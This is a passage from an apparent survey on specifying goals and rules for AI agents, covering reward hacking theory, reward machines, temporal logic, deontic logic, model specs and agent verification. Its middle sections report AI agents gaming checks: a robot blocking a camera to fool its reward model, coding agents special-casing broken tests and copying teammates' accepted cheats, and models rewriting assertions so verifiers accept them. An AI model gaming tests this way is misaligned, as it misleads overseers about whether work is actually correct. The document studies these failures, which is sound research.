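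The harmless case stays harmless only if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. If it can also choose at random, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly by chance, a pair of true and proxy rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same score. A policy's score is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each policy can be pictured as a point with these frequencies as its coordinates. Policies with equal true scores lie on a flat sheet, and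 so do policies with equal proxy scores. Unless the two sets of sheets are parallel, some direction raises one score and lowers the other, and policies that act partly by chance fill the space so densely that some policy always lies in that direction.

Restricting attention to policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because those policies also fill a small region of the space. But if the agent can only choose from a finite list of policies, and at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-trivial unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking. A BDI agent with a fixed library of plans is closer to this case than a neural network is, although its designer may not have found a safe proxy.

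The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. A true reward and a proxy count as a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, even if training would never find those policies. Skalse and colleagues call this definition arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a weaker definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. On this definition, a self-driving car that exploits a quirk in its reward but still drives better than people do isn't hacking. The strict definition is useful for showing that simplified rewards have no general guarantee, and the weaker one for identifying the failures that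 a developer would have to fix.

### Tasks that no memoryless reward can express

A designer who knows exactly what people want may still be unable to write it as a reward. In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, and most of these are *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some simple tasks can't be written as Markov rewards. One is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. A Markov reward for stepping left from a square can't depend on whether the agent was moving left when it arrived there.

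Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Suppose, for instance, that a robot passes through two rooms and must leave the lamp on in exactly one of them. Let x be the extra reward for leaving the first lamp on instead of off, and y the same for the second.

| First lamp | Second lamp | Acceptable? | Extra reward |
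|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Yes | x |
| Off | On | Yes | y |
| On | On | No | x + y |
| Off | Off | No | 0 |

For both acceptable outcomes to earn more reward than leaving the lamps off, x and y must be positive. But then x + y is larger than either, so for any such values the robot earns the most by leaving both lamps on.

Abel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that takes a finite environment and a task, and returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some tasks with no suitable reward under nearly every setting they tried. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, so the designer needs to know where the agent will be used. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends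 the work to tasks with several objectives, tasks that require risk aversion, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

All of this applies to rewards without memory. A reward for the second lamp that could depend on the first would not have this problem.

### "Always avoid A and eventually reach B"

Consider a delivery robot that must always stay out of area A and must eventually reach area B. The task takes one line of temporal logic:

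G ¬A ∧ F B

Every run either satisfies this formula or violates it. A run that enters A fails, and so does one that never reaches B. Reaching B after 12 steps is no better than reaching it after 12,000. If the robot's movements are partly random, the natural objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, which means taking the safest route, however long it is.

A naive reward for the same task might give +10 for reaching B, which ends the run, −1 for each step and −5 for entering A. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses A, while the detour takes twelve. Ignoring discounting, the direct route earns 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 and the detour earns 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot learns to drive through A. Any penalty above 8 would fix the problem on this map, but the penalty would have to exceed 30 on a map where the detour is thirty steps longer than the direct route. The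 designer therefore has to guess how large to make the penalty, whereas the formula doesn't include one.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, proposed something between the two. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that runs alongside the environment. It changes state when certain events happen, and its state determines what the agent earns, which gives the reward a limited memory. In their main example, a robot must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has one state for before the robot picks up the coffee and another for afterwards. Delivery earns 1 point, and stepping on a decoration ends the run with nothing. The machine for A and B is simpler still:

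| Machine's state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Robot is in neither A nor B | Under way | 0 |
| Under way | Robot enters A | Failed; the run ends | 0 |
| Under way | Robot enters B without touching A | Arrived; the run ends | 1 |

Driving through A now earns nothing, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. A machine can also solve the lamp problem by using a different state depending on whether the first lamp is on. It can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room, because it has only finitely many states. The agent can also use the machine's structure to learn faster. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, the algorithm works out what that step would have earned in the machine's other state, so the agent learns the way to the office in advance.

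The machine still doesn't match the formula exactly. With γ = 0.9, a four-step route with a 30% chance of slipping into A is worth 0.7 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.46, while a safe twelve-step route is worth only 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. The robot therefore takes the risky route, although the safe one is more likely to satisfy the formula. The machine also stops checking once the robot reaches B, so it expresses ¬A U B, "avoid A until reaching B". If the robot carries on working afterwards, the machine can never reward it for having avoided A forever. The designer could subtract a point for entering A later, but with γ = 0.99, a robot that reaches B at step 10 and enters A at step 110 would still get 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57, even though that run violates the formula.

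Training directly on the formula would avoid these mismatches, but it makes successful learning harder to guarantee. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies agents that learn to satisfy formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), the kind used here. It shows that an algorithm can guarantee a high probability of finding a nearly optimal policy in any environment, after a limited number of trials, only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the formula is satisfied. "Avoid A for 100 steps and reach B within them" meets this condition, but F B, G ¬A and their combination do not.

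The argument needs only two buttons. One eventually opens the way to B and the other eventually drops the robot into a trap, but each press has only a small probability p of doing anything. Until something happens, the robot can't tell the buttons apart, and the best it can do is guess. To keep the chance of ending up with a bad policy below δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 when p is 0.01, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because the robot doesn't know p, no number fixed in advance is enough. Discounted rewards escape this problem because anything that takes so long to happen is worth almost nothing. The same feature causes the mismatches with the formula.

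This limit comes from learning, not from the formula itself. A model checker already has a graph of every possible move, so it can find out whether the robot can reach B with an ordinary search. The classical approach assumed that the designer knows what the agent's actions will do, and that assumption failed. Some of the guarantee returns when part of that knowledge is available. For example, Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that works if someone supplies the smallest transition probability in the environment.

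The formula and the reward machine also both depend on explicit symbols. A component has to report when the robot is in A or B. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it the *labelling function*. In a grid world, it looks up coordinates. For a robot with a camera, it would probably be a trained classifier, and a robot that causes the classifier to report B wrongly earns the same point as one that reaches B.

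### Learning the reward from people

Writing a reward by hand means putting numbers on things that people rarely price. Abel and colleagues quote a remark that it is hard to put "a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork". The main reply has been to learn the reward from people instead. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm watches someone perform a task and infers which reward would explain the behaviour. In preference-based methods, people compare pairs of actions or runs and pick the better one. Developers then train a network, called a reward model, to give scores x and y to the two runs that fit those choices, often by assuming that

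P(first run preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x − y))

Under this formula, if the first run scores 2 points higher than the second, people would choose it about 88% of the time. The agent then trains on the network's scores. Nobody has to define "clean", because people only have to recognise it.

This also reduces the need for careful human judgement, which is the hardest input to obtain. Amodei and colleagues suggest that a cleaning robot's real objective might be how happy users would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. No one can do that for every training run, but an agent that receives a few such evaluations could learn that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts them well, and later that the amount of visible dirt predicts them nearly as well and takes even less effort to check.

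A learned reward is still a proxy, and agents can game it too. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead tricked the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. They also describe a pattern common to hand-written and learned rewards, in which the true and proxy scores rise together at first, then the true score suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. This pattern is dangerous because the early agreement gives developers reason to trust the proxy shortly before it fails. Skalse and colleagues also summarise 2022 experiments in which Pan and colleagues built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

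Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before relying on it. They acknowledged in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care. Another option is to keep correcting the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, for its own repair method, that the corrected reward is not hackable in the weaker sense, so optimising it does not leave the agent with a worse policy than the one it started from.

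Learning the reward is probably the best available approach for tasks such as tidying a room, where people can recognize a good result. It works less well where people are easy to fool or can't inspect the result. People also can't find a missing condition by reading a reward model, as they could with a logical formula.

### Measurements of cheating in 2026

Developers now train many language-model agents on a third kind of reward, the result of an automatic check such as a set of software tests. Such a check looks more like a planner's goal than like a quantity of dirt, because the code either passes or fails. But a program can pass by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers. Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety worked on CheatBench, a benchmark for such shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* attributes the problem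 partly to training on such rewards.

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the reward hacking rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

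CheatBench, released in October 2026, gave higher rates. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. The rates depend on the choice of scenarios, so neither set of figures measures how often these agents cheat in ordinary work. Both sets show large differences between models, which suggests that current training methods do not make frequent cheating unavoidable.

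Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what triggers the behaviour. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about four fifths of them running one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it could not complete the task. The problem is like the vacuum cleaner example with the threshold set at 3 points, because honest work can't satisfy the stated check in either case.

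When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out. The sentence only described how the scoring worked and didn't lift the ban on cheating, but it led many agents to follow the score instead of the rule.

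Examples had an even stronger effect. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer screened the work, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. The "accepted" label works as permission, and the cheat shows the agent a method it might not have found. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

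Admitting that the specification was wrong reduced cheating but did not eliminate it in every model. A note that the visible test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

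Agents sometimes kept cheating on new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none cheated on the second. Every task was a programming problem with one broken test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which are harder to game but still only a proxy for correct code.

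### How much of this is the old problem

Russell and Norvig described the vacuum cleaner example in a textbook about agents in general, long before deep learning, and it applies almost unchanged to today's agents. Specifying rewards therefore revives the problem of specifying goals. Learned rewards and software tests are new stand-ins for what people want, but the problem has the same structure.

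The main change is that reinforcement learning uses the measure to produce the agent. Russell and Norvig treated it as something that outside observers apply to judge an agent, and noted that the agent's program need not contain it. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and strengthens whichever score well, so a flaw in the measure that an examiner might once have noticed from the results can shape the agent before anyone examines it. Correcting the measure afterwards is also harder. An engineer can replace a bad goal in a planner's goal store, but a trained network keeps the tendencies that its old reward produced until someone retrains it. Many of Vaid's agents cheated even though their weights were fixed and passing the tests earned them no further training reward.

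Some of the difficulty is new and comes from using numbers in place of formulas. A planner's goal can require exactly one lamp to be on, (on₁ ∧ ¬on₂) ∨ (¬on₁ ∧ on₂), which no memoryless reward can do. Going back to formulas solves that problem, but an agent that must learn how its world works is then not guaranteed to learn to satisfy most formulas unless the designer sets a deadline or knows something about that world in advance.

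## Rules in logic and rules in plain language

People usually give an agent rules along with its task, such as to ask before spending money or to give way to other aircraft. An agent can break a rule and carry on with the task, so its designer also has to decide what it should do after breaking one. Researchers who built logic-based agents wrote such rules in a notation taken from philosophy, while companies that train language models write theirs in ordinary prose.

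### Obligation as a logical operator

Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into its modern form in 1951, adds an operator O to ordinary logic. Op means that p ought to be true. If O¬p holds, p is forbidden, and otherwise it is permitted. In the standard version, Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which nobody breaks a rule. The logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden:

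Op → ¬O¬p

The logics of desire and intention that *Verifying autonomous systems* lists for BDI theory obey the same axioms. Some designers also gave their agents a separate store of obligations. In 2001 Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues proposed the BOID architecture, in which beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can each lead to a different action, and the agent resolves conflicts using a fixed ranking. They called an agent social if it ranks obligations above desires, and selfish if it does the reverse.

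### When the agent has already broken a rule

Many practical rules apply only after someone has broken another rule, as in "do not do X, but if you do X, then do Y." Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty rules, and in 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic can't handle them. Suppose an agent looks after a client's files. Let d mean that it deletes a certain file, and let n mean that it notifies the client of the deletion.

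| Rule or fact | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent must not delete the file | O¬d |
| If it has not deleted the file, it must not report a deletion | O(¬d → ¬n) |
| If it deletes the file, it must notify the client | d → On |
| It deletes the file | d |

Nobody would find these four sentences contradictory. But in every ideal world the file survives and the agent reports nothing, so O¬n is true. Because the agent deleted the file, the rule about notifying the client gives On. The axiom doesn't allow both, so a sensible set of instructions becomes inconsistent in this logic as soon as the agent breaks one of them. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the agent ought to delete every other file.

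The designer could instead write the notification rule as O(d → n). This removes the contradiction but makes the rule trivially true. No ideal world contains a deletion, so "if the agent deletes the file, it must notify the client" holds in all of them, and so does "if the agent deletes the file, it must delete the backups too".

Standard deontic logic only separates ideal worlds from the rest, but a contrary-to-duty rule requires comparing worlds that are already bad. Later systems therefore rank all worlds from better to worse. In these systems, O(n | d) means that n holds in the best of the worlds where d holds. The best worlds overall contain no deletion and no report, and the best worlds with a deletion are those in which the client is told about it, so the two duties no longer conflict. However, On doesn't follow from O(n | d) and d, so the designer has to add a principle for when a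 conditional duty becomes one to act on. This principle can often be based on time, because once the file is gone, only worlds with a deletion are still possible. But that doesn't help when the violation and the fallback happen together, as in James Forrester's 1984 example of a murderer who is obliged, if he kills at all, to kill gently.

A reward function can express the same ranking, for instance with 0 points for leaving the file alone, −1 for deleting it and notifying the client, and −10 for deleting it silently. But these numbers also allow other rewards to outweigh the penalty for deletion. If deleting the file earns 5 points elsewhere, the agent will delete it and notify the client.

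### Why no program can check every set of rules

A designer would like to find contradictions in an agent's rules before the agent does. If the rules concern a fixed list of items, a program can try every combination of facts about them. Ten yes-or-no facts give only 1,024 combinations. First-order logic also allows rules about all objects of some kind, without fixing how many there are. Suppose that at least one file exists, every file has a backup, every backup is a file, and every backup is newer than the file it copies. No real disk can satisfy these rules, because the newest file would need a newer backup. Yet the rules don't contradict each other, since an endless series of files would satisfy them. A program that looked for an example by trying one file, then two, then three would never stop.

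Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every set of first-order rules, whether the set is consistent. This is because first-order rules can describe a computer program. One rule gives the program's starting state, others define each step in terms of the one before, and a final rule specifies that the program never halts. If the program halts, the rules imply both that it halts and that it doesn't. If it runs forever, its run satisfies all of them. The rules are therefore consistent exactly when the program runs forever, and Turing had shown that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

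A program that generates every possible proof in turn will eventually reach a contradiction if one exists, but until it finds one, the designer can't tell whether the rules are consistent or the search needs more time. Designers avoid this problem by restricting what the rules can express, as Weld and Etzioni did with their dont-disturb constraints. Fisher and colleagues used temporal logic without "for every object", which allows a program to always determine whether the rules are consistent.

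### Three Rules of the Air

Regulators will not let an unmanned aircraft share civil airspace unless it behaves at least as well as one with a pilot. "Human equivalent" behavior is hard to specify, so Fisher and colleagues started from the Rules of the Air, the regulations that tell pilots how to fly. They turned three of these rules into formulas and used a model checker to show that a small decision-making agent satisfied them. In the formulas, B means "the agent believes" and G, as before, means "always".

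| Rule for pilots, in brief | Formula for the agent |
|---|---|
| When two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must alter course to the right | G(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | G((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) → ¬B direction(right)) |
| Do not taxi without permission | G(B taxiing → B taxiClearanceGiven) |

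None of the formulas contains an obligation operator. The pilot's "shall" has become "always", so the formulas describe an agent that never breaks a rule and don't specify what it should do after breaking one. An engineer could add a rule that an aircraft taxiing without clearance must eventually stop. But any agent that satisfies the taxiing formula would also satisfy this rule, whatever it would do after a mistake, just as O(d → n) was true for the wrong reason. To test the added rule, the engineer would have to start the model checker from a state in which the aircraft is already taxiing without clearance.

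Translating the rules into logic also changed their content. The head-on formula drops the condition that the aircraft might collide, and all three formulas concern what the agent believes rather than what the aircraft does. An agent with a faulty sensor can therefore satisfy them while flying straight at another plane.

Fisher and colleagues add that this kind of checking can expose inconsistencies in the rules themselves. They don't give an example, but two of the rules, as they quote them, seem to conflict. An aircraft that meets another head-on has to turn right, and an aircraft near an aerodrome has to make all its turns to the left. A human pilot who met another aircraft head-on near an aerodrome would turn right without hesitating. The formula for the second rule allows this only because Fisher and colleagues define changeHeading as turning for the purpose of navigation, which leaves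 out a turn to avoid a collision. If changeHeading covered every turn, no agent could satisfy both formulas in that situation. Whoever wrote the formula had to decide whether the rule covers turns to avoid a collision, which the English text leaves to common sense.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the Rules of the Air is a long document written by the developer, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The Model Spec consists of English principles, commentary and sample conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework", but it is formal only in the sense of being official.

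The Model Spec resolves conflicts between instructions through a "chain of command". Root-level instructions come only from the Spec itself. Below them, developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model within the developers' limits. A user can override a user-level principle by asking explicitly, while guidelines, the lowest level, give way even to an implied preference. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. Lawyers have long resolved conflicts between statutes by the rank of the authority and by date. BOID similarly resolved conflicts with a fixed ranking, whereas standard deontic logic ruled them out.

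The rule about later instructions is awkward when a user wants to be held to an earlier decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses such a case in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a November 2026 commentary. A user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under the Spec, the model should check with the user before ordering if they seem to have forgotten the earlier instruction, but place the order if they say "even though I told you not to". Mowshowitz would let users make their earlier instructions harder to override.

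In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says it did so because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Faithfulness is the foundation, but it doesn't mean literal obedience. In an example described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. Mowshowitz observes that the five values frequently conflict, so much of the document is about trade-offs.

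In one change, the principle that the model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. It no longer ranks as what Weld and Etzioni call a dont-disturb constraint, which no order from the user could outweigh. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise.

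The Spec also contains contrary-to-duty rules. For example, a model should stay under human oversight, and should flag any evidence that it is misaligned or that oversight has been compromised. A reader of English has no difficulty with "don't do this, but own up if you do". Chisholm's puzzle doesn't arise here because it came from translating such rules into formulas. It is likely to return if anyone translates the Spec into standard deontic logic.

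Anthropic relies more on explanation. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that the constitution sets out the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, with the model as its main intended reader. It uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" on the grounds that a model trained on human text will probably reason with human concepts. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with the Model Spec's rules of action. Reasons can guide a model in cases that nobody listed, but an examiner can more easily check whether a model took a specific action, such as ordering a cake, than whether it acted wisely.

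Both companies say that their models don't fully live up to these documents, which therefore describe intended behaviour and guarantee none of it.

### Searching a document for conflicts

A program can't search English prose for contradictions the way a theorem prover searches formulas, so researchers look for requests on which the document fails to give clear guidance. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Other versions of each request favored one of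 the two values more strongly. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, including about 300,000 that were distinct enough to draw different responses.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered. For each value, one of the twelve, Claude 4 Opus, wrote a scale from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it), which Zhang and colleagues used to score every answer. The measure of disagreement is

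D = max(σ₁, σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. If half the models score 6 and the other half 0 on either value, D is 3. Zhang and colleagues counted a D of 1.5 or more as high, and found substantial divergence across most models in over 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues used this to look for faults in OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed specification then public. When five OpenAI models answer a request in very different ways, they cover many of the possible answers, so if all five break the Spec, perhaps no answer could have satisfied it. All five broke it in 0.7% of the scenarios on which they disagreed least and in 9.7% of those on which they disagreed most. When the researchers read such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other and wording open to several interpretations.

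The 9.7% is not a count of contradictions, because models from one company can share a fault from training, and an answer also counted as a failure if the judges found its compliance ambiguous. The results also suggest that the Spec has gaps, where it gives too little guidance. In 17.9% of a sample of 1,000 scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, all five answers were judged to comply with the Spec even though they differed widely.

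*Mind the Gap* (2026), citing 2025 work by Buyl and colleagues, points out that the annotators and training algorithms that rank a model's answers settle the questions a document leaves open. Settling them involves the same kind of decision as the one about changeHeading, but leaves no formula to inspect.

### Who decides whether a model complied

Given a formula and a record of what the agent did, any two correct checkers reach the same verdict. Compliance with a document like the Model Spec depends on who reads it. Zhang and colleagues gave the whole Spec to three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked each to rate every answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers often report a corrected figure, kappa:

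κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.42, which implies that judges giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 48% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the Spec's principles. All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the most contentious scenarios by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. These requests were deliberately difficult, and judges would probably agree more often on everyday ones.

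OpenAI's own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), uses 596 everyday requests to cover 225 clauses of the Spec. In one, a developer has set up a bot that may only reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The developer outranks the user, so the Spec requires the bot to write only one. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. Scores rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts don't yet cover agents that use tools or users who try to trick the model.

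The grader also receives a short rubric for each prompt that spells out what compliance means in that case. Researchers reviewed every rubric and tested it on sample answers that people had already labelled. Guo and Wolfe say that the Spec should in theory be enough, but that rubrics make the grading more accurate in practice. A rubric acts as a small extra specification, much closer to a formula than the clause it interprets, since there is little room to dispute whether an answer "outputs only a single haiku". The highest-scoring model was also the grader. Human-checked rubrics limit how far it could favour its own answers, but they don't make it an independent judge.

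*SpecEval* (2025) turned this kind of self-assessment into a measure. It audited 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its main test, "three-way consistency", a company's model judges its own answers against the company's document. The company can't easily blame a low score on a hostile outside reader. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model that misunderstands a clause may make the same mistake in both answering and judging.

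A plain-language document is therefore a specification only where competent judges agree on what would violate it. The clause behind the haiku example meets that standard, but "act with care" on its own hardly does. Even where judges agree, they examine only a sample of conversations, whereas a model checker covers every state in its model. However, some of a formula's precision depends on a labelling function, which in the Rules of the Air example must determine when the aircraft is near an aerodrome.

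Plain language has a clear advantage for validity, which is whether the rules are the right ones. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world on how models should behave. They largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response to disagreements. Such a survey would be hard to run if the rules were written in temporal logic.

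### Translating sentences into formulas

One way to combine the two is for people to write rules in English and a language model to translate them into logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and checking the plans of language-model agents, and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. Translations usually have correct syntax but often the wrong meaning.

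One of their examples of a safety requirement is that an agent must log in before it reads any data. These two formulas both look like reasonable translations:

- (¬read U login) ∨ G ¬read
- G(read → F login)

An agent satisfies the upper formula if it reads nothing until it has logged in, or never reads anything. The lower formula requires a login at the same time as each read or later, so an agent that reads the data first and logs in afterwards satisfies it. A model checker would accept either formula as input and could return a valid proof for the wrong one. Dantas and colleagues call this problem false assurance.

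The best-known measurements of the problem come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark that tested translation from English into PDDL, a standard language for describing a planning problem's objects, starting state and goal. GPT-4o's translations had the right meaning 24.8% of the time, and the best model the researchers trained for the task reached 34.2%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures show where the difficulty lay but not how well a current model would do.

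*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests a later step in the process. It gave 15 open-weight models 630 C programs, each with an assertion to prove, such as that every element of an array is zero. The models had to supply the other statements a verifier needs, above all loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats. Of the 360 newer programs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved 15.7% on its first attempt and 47.5% within 32 attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25.8% of these programs in five separate attempts with its thinking mode on, but 57.5% when it could revise its work over five rounds using the verifier's responses.

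Those figures exclude answers in which the model had altered the program or the assertion. Counting these answers as failures lowered measured accuracy by about 20%. In one case, the model replaced the assertion that every element is zero with one that allowed some elements to be 1 under a certain condition, and the verifier accepted it. The change was harmless because the condition could never arise in an array of that size, but the model had still replaced the claim it was asked to prove. This is the same reward hacking described in the previous section, but with a proof checker instead of software tests.

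Xu and colleagues could catch these substitutions automatically because the original assertion was a formula, and a program can compare two formulas symbol by symbol. A rule first written in English has no original formula to compare with. Someone who understands both English and the formal language has to read the translation and decide whether it means the same thing, or at least check it against a few cases, such as an agent that reads the data before logging in.

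## Proving that an agent decides as specified

After people agree on a formula, an engineer still has to show that the agent satisfies it. Ordinary model checking examines a simplified graph of the system, so it can miss a fault in the software if the graph is wrong. Researchers working on BDI agents developed an alternative, program model checking, which runs the agent's actual code along every path it could take.

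### Gwendolen and AJPF

Gwendolen is a programming language for BDI agents, designed alongside a model checker. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, wrote that they did not intend it for real programming, but engineers have since used versions of it on satellite hardware in a test facility and on a nuclear-inspection robot in a laboratory. A Gwendolen program lists the agent's initial beliefs, its goals and a set of plans, each of which has the form

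trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, such as a new belief or a new goal. The guard is a condition on what the agent believes and wants, and the body is a list of steps. The agent works through its plans in a reasoning cycle like the shopping agent's. Gwendolen also keeps a record of every action the agent has taken, only so that a formula can refer to it.

The model checker is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), an extension of a tool for checking Java programs. Its formulas combine the usual temporal operators with operators for what the agent believes (B), intends (I) and has just done (A), as Bordini, Dennis and colleagues describe in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*. B f is true when f is in the agent's belief store, and I f is true when the agent has the goal f and has already chosen a plan for it.

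AJPF negates the required property and turns the result into a state machine that recognises violations. It runs this machine alongside the agent and updates it after every reasoning cycle. Wherever the program could continue in more than one way, AJPF saves the state, follows one branch, then returns to follow the next. As in ordinary model checking, it reports a violation as the sequence of steps that leads to it, and it requires the agent to have a finite number of possible states.

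Treating stretches of the reasoning cycle as single steps makes checking much faster. In a test where an agent had to pick up an object, the unmodified Java tool visited 11,080 states in about seven minutes, while AJPF visited 11 in four seconds. But AJPF can miss a violation that appears and disappears within a cycle.

### A robot searching for survivors

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, applied the method to a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented as a grid of nine squares. The robot goes to a square it hasn't checked. If its sensors report no survivor, it records the square as empty and moves on. Its goal is to reach a point where it can leave, and the engineers wanted to be sure that it never gives up early:

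G(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

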